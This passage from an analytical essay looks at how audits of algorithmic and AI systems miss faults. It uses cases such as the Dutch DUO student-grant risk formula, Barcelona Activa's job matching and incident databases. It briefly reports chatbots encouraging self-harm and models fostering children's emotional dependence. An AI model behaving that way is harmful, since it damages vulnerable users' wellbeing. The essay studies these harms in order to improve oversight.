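Failures that a tool misses can also come to light when people notice that a system has hurt them, but this is unlikely if the harm to each person is small. Suppose hiring software reduces the chance of an interview from 10% to 8% for one group. Over 100,000 applications, the group loses 2,000 interviews. But someone in that group who applies for 20 jobs can expect 1.6 interviews instead of 2, a difference that nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

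Slow harm is hard to notice for a similar reason. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. Its records come from journalists, litigants, regulators and companies, and none contains a child's own account. Such harm is also hard to detect with test suites, because a model can give an acceptable answer to each prompt and still encourage dependence over months of conversation.

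People also can't complain about a system if they don't know that it affected them. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple formula to help decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The formula gave more than 350,000 students a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. It contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, which went unnoticed for over ten years. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

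Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used software to sort students from 2014 into three clusters without data on their origins. In one cluster, DUO's formula rated 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In another, these figures were 3% and 10%. Students whose addresses investigators checked could not see this pattern. DUO also could not easily tell how often its scores were wrong, because it knew the true outcome only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed, about 1% of those in the audit.

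Sometimes the affected people don't appear in the data. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which uses a commercial platform to search for candidates. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the agency's records of candidates and vacancies. A fairness toolkit can't compute a selection rate for a group with no members, so it would have reported nothing about them. The audit found the gap by comparing the records with a labour force survey.

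### Private results and systems that change

Even when an assessment finds a problem, outsiders may never hear of it. The Dutch asylum agency COA tested an algorithm called GeoMatch, which helps decide where to house refugees who have received residence permits. Independent bodies had assessed its risks in confidential reports, one of which warned that some variables clearly related to ethnicity and created "a high risk of discrimination". Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that the pilot went ahead despite such warnings. The public learned of the assessors' concerns only because researchers and journalists analysed the documents.

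Companies can keep their failures private too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable when the records are internal. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US financial regulator. When a company hadn't disclosed the relevant risk, the comparison couldn't show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had kept the cost private.

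A correct test result can also go out of date. In Barcelona, the gender gap in who reached employers' shortlists shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2017 alone would have misrepresented the service as it was in 2022. Gaps can grow too, as candidates, jobs, staff habits or software change. Barcelona Activa had no access to the platform's matching rules, so it might not have known if an update changed them.

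### Who has a reason to look

Looking for faults that a tool missed costs money, and the people best placed to do it often have no reason to pay. A toolmaker that finds its product misses half of all faults will probably sell fewer copies. A vendor with a clean audit risks losing it by looking further, and an employer that discovers discrimination may face a lawsuit.

Public bodies can also fail to check their models for bias. In response to journalists' questions, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Funding can limit what auditors measure. The Barcelona audit identified possible privacy and governance risks but didn't measure them, because its funding covered only bias and fairness.

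### Checking a sample of cleared cases

Random checks of cleared systems are the most direct remedy for verification bias. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that their method greatly reduced the error that comes from treating the checked cases as the full set. They also applied it to a program that searched 3,336 patients' records for recurrences of breast cancer, using samples of 125 to 175 of the patients the program had cleared. This is good evidence that the statistics work, but the method assumes that a doctor who reads a patient's file always reaches the right answer, and an investigator who examines hiring software has no equally reliable check.

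Cleared cases have to be checked as thoroughly as flagged ones. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients whose result suggested a fracture were supposed to get an X-ray, and the others a telephone call a week or so later. But 181 of the patients with a reassuring result had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the figures, the reliability of a reassuring result fell below the test's 97% target. A regulator would also risk overestimating how reliable its clearances are if it inspected flagged systems but only sent a questionnaire to the makers of cleared ones.

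Random samples work less well when faults are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 systems are faulty and the tool finds 5, a random tenth of the cleared systems will contain none of the other 5 about 59% of the time, and the tool will appear to have found every fault. If the sample contains one, the estimated sensitivity will be 33%, below the true 50%. Tang and colleagues suggest using a first sample to see whether misses are concentrated among certain kinds of cases, then checking more of those cases. In their simulations, this helped when the risk scores predicted where the misses were, and otherwise made little difference.

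The random checks also look unproductive. In the example of 1,000 systems, 74 investigations of flagged systems would find about 57 faults, while the random sample would find 20. A regulator that has to justify its budget by the number of faults it finds will be tempted to skip the sample, so a law or a funder may have to require it.

Random checks of decisions about individuals can themselves be a burden. The Participation Council wrote that only about 3% of welfare applications in Amsterdam are fraudulent, so investigating 100 random applicants would mean examining the finances of about 97 people who had committed no fraud. Checks that use only documents the city already has would be easier to justify.

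### Incident reports

An incident can reveal that a tool missed something, if someone can link it to a system that the tool had cleared. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes current reporting duties as narrow. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but doesn't require the authorities to publish them. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a handful of leading developers and very severe events. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI.

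Public databases fill part of the gap, but they rely mostly on news stories, so they capture dramatic events much better than slow or widespread harm. Their counts can also be very unstable. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of cases rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, so nearly all of the increase must have come from a few broader entries, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Without that statement, the estimate might have been far lower, even with the same amount of harm.

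A database can thus give a minimum number of misses but not a tool's sensitivity. If incident reports exposed 10 of the 200 faults missed in the example, the tool would appear to find 95% of faults, still nearly double the true figure. Reports would be more useful for evaluating tools if they recorded which audits and tests the system had passed. Investigators could then at least notice when many of the systems involved in incidents had passed the same tool's checks.

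### Monitoring outcomes

Amsterdam's pilot is the best evidence for monitoring systems in use, because it exposed a problem that the earlier test had missed. But real applicants faced investigations because of a faulty model. A second trial, on new applications and without consequences for applicants, might have revealed the reversal.

The Barcelona audit also supports continuous monitoring, because the gender gap changed so much over five years. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which conducts such audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the change in the figures is a good argument in itself. The audit shows that monitoring requires extensive records. Barcelona Activa didn't record which candidates the platform filtered out or systematically track what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer, and 24% of the records didn't include gender.

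The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to monitor them after release. Galdón-Clavell reports that the deadline for complying with the rules on these systems is now December 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Unless a provider had to commit to an analysis in advance, it could collect plenty of data and still choose an analysis that makes its system look good.

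### Complaints and objections

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and they cost little to collect. In the DUO case, an audit followed once people had raised concerns, but by then the formula had been in use for about a decade. Telling students earlier that a formula had influenced their selection might have helped, though each student would still have seen only their own case. An ombudsman who receives many complaints and can demand an agency's records is much more likely to notice a pattern.

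People can also object before a system goes into use. Amsterdam's Participation Council warned about discrimination more than a year before the pilot, and the city improved the model as a result. The council had correctly identified a risk that the city's experts thought they had dealt with. The pilot doesn't prove that all of the council's objections were right, and some members might have opposed any such system. The council could only give advice, and the city has since abolished it.
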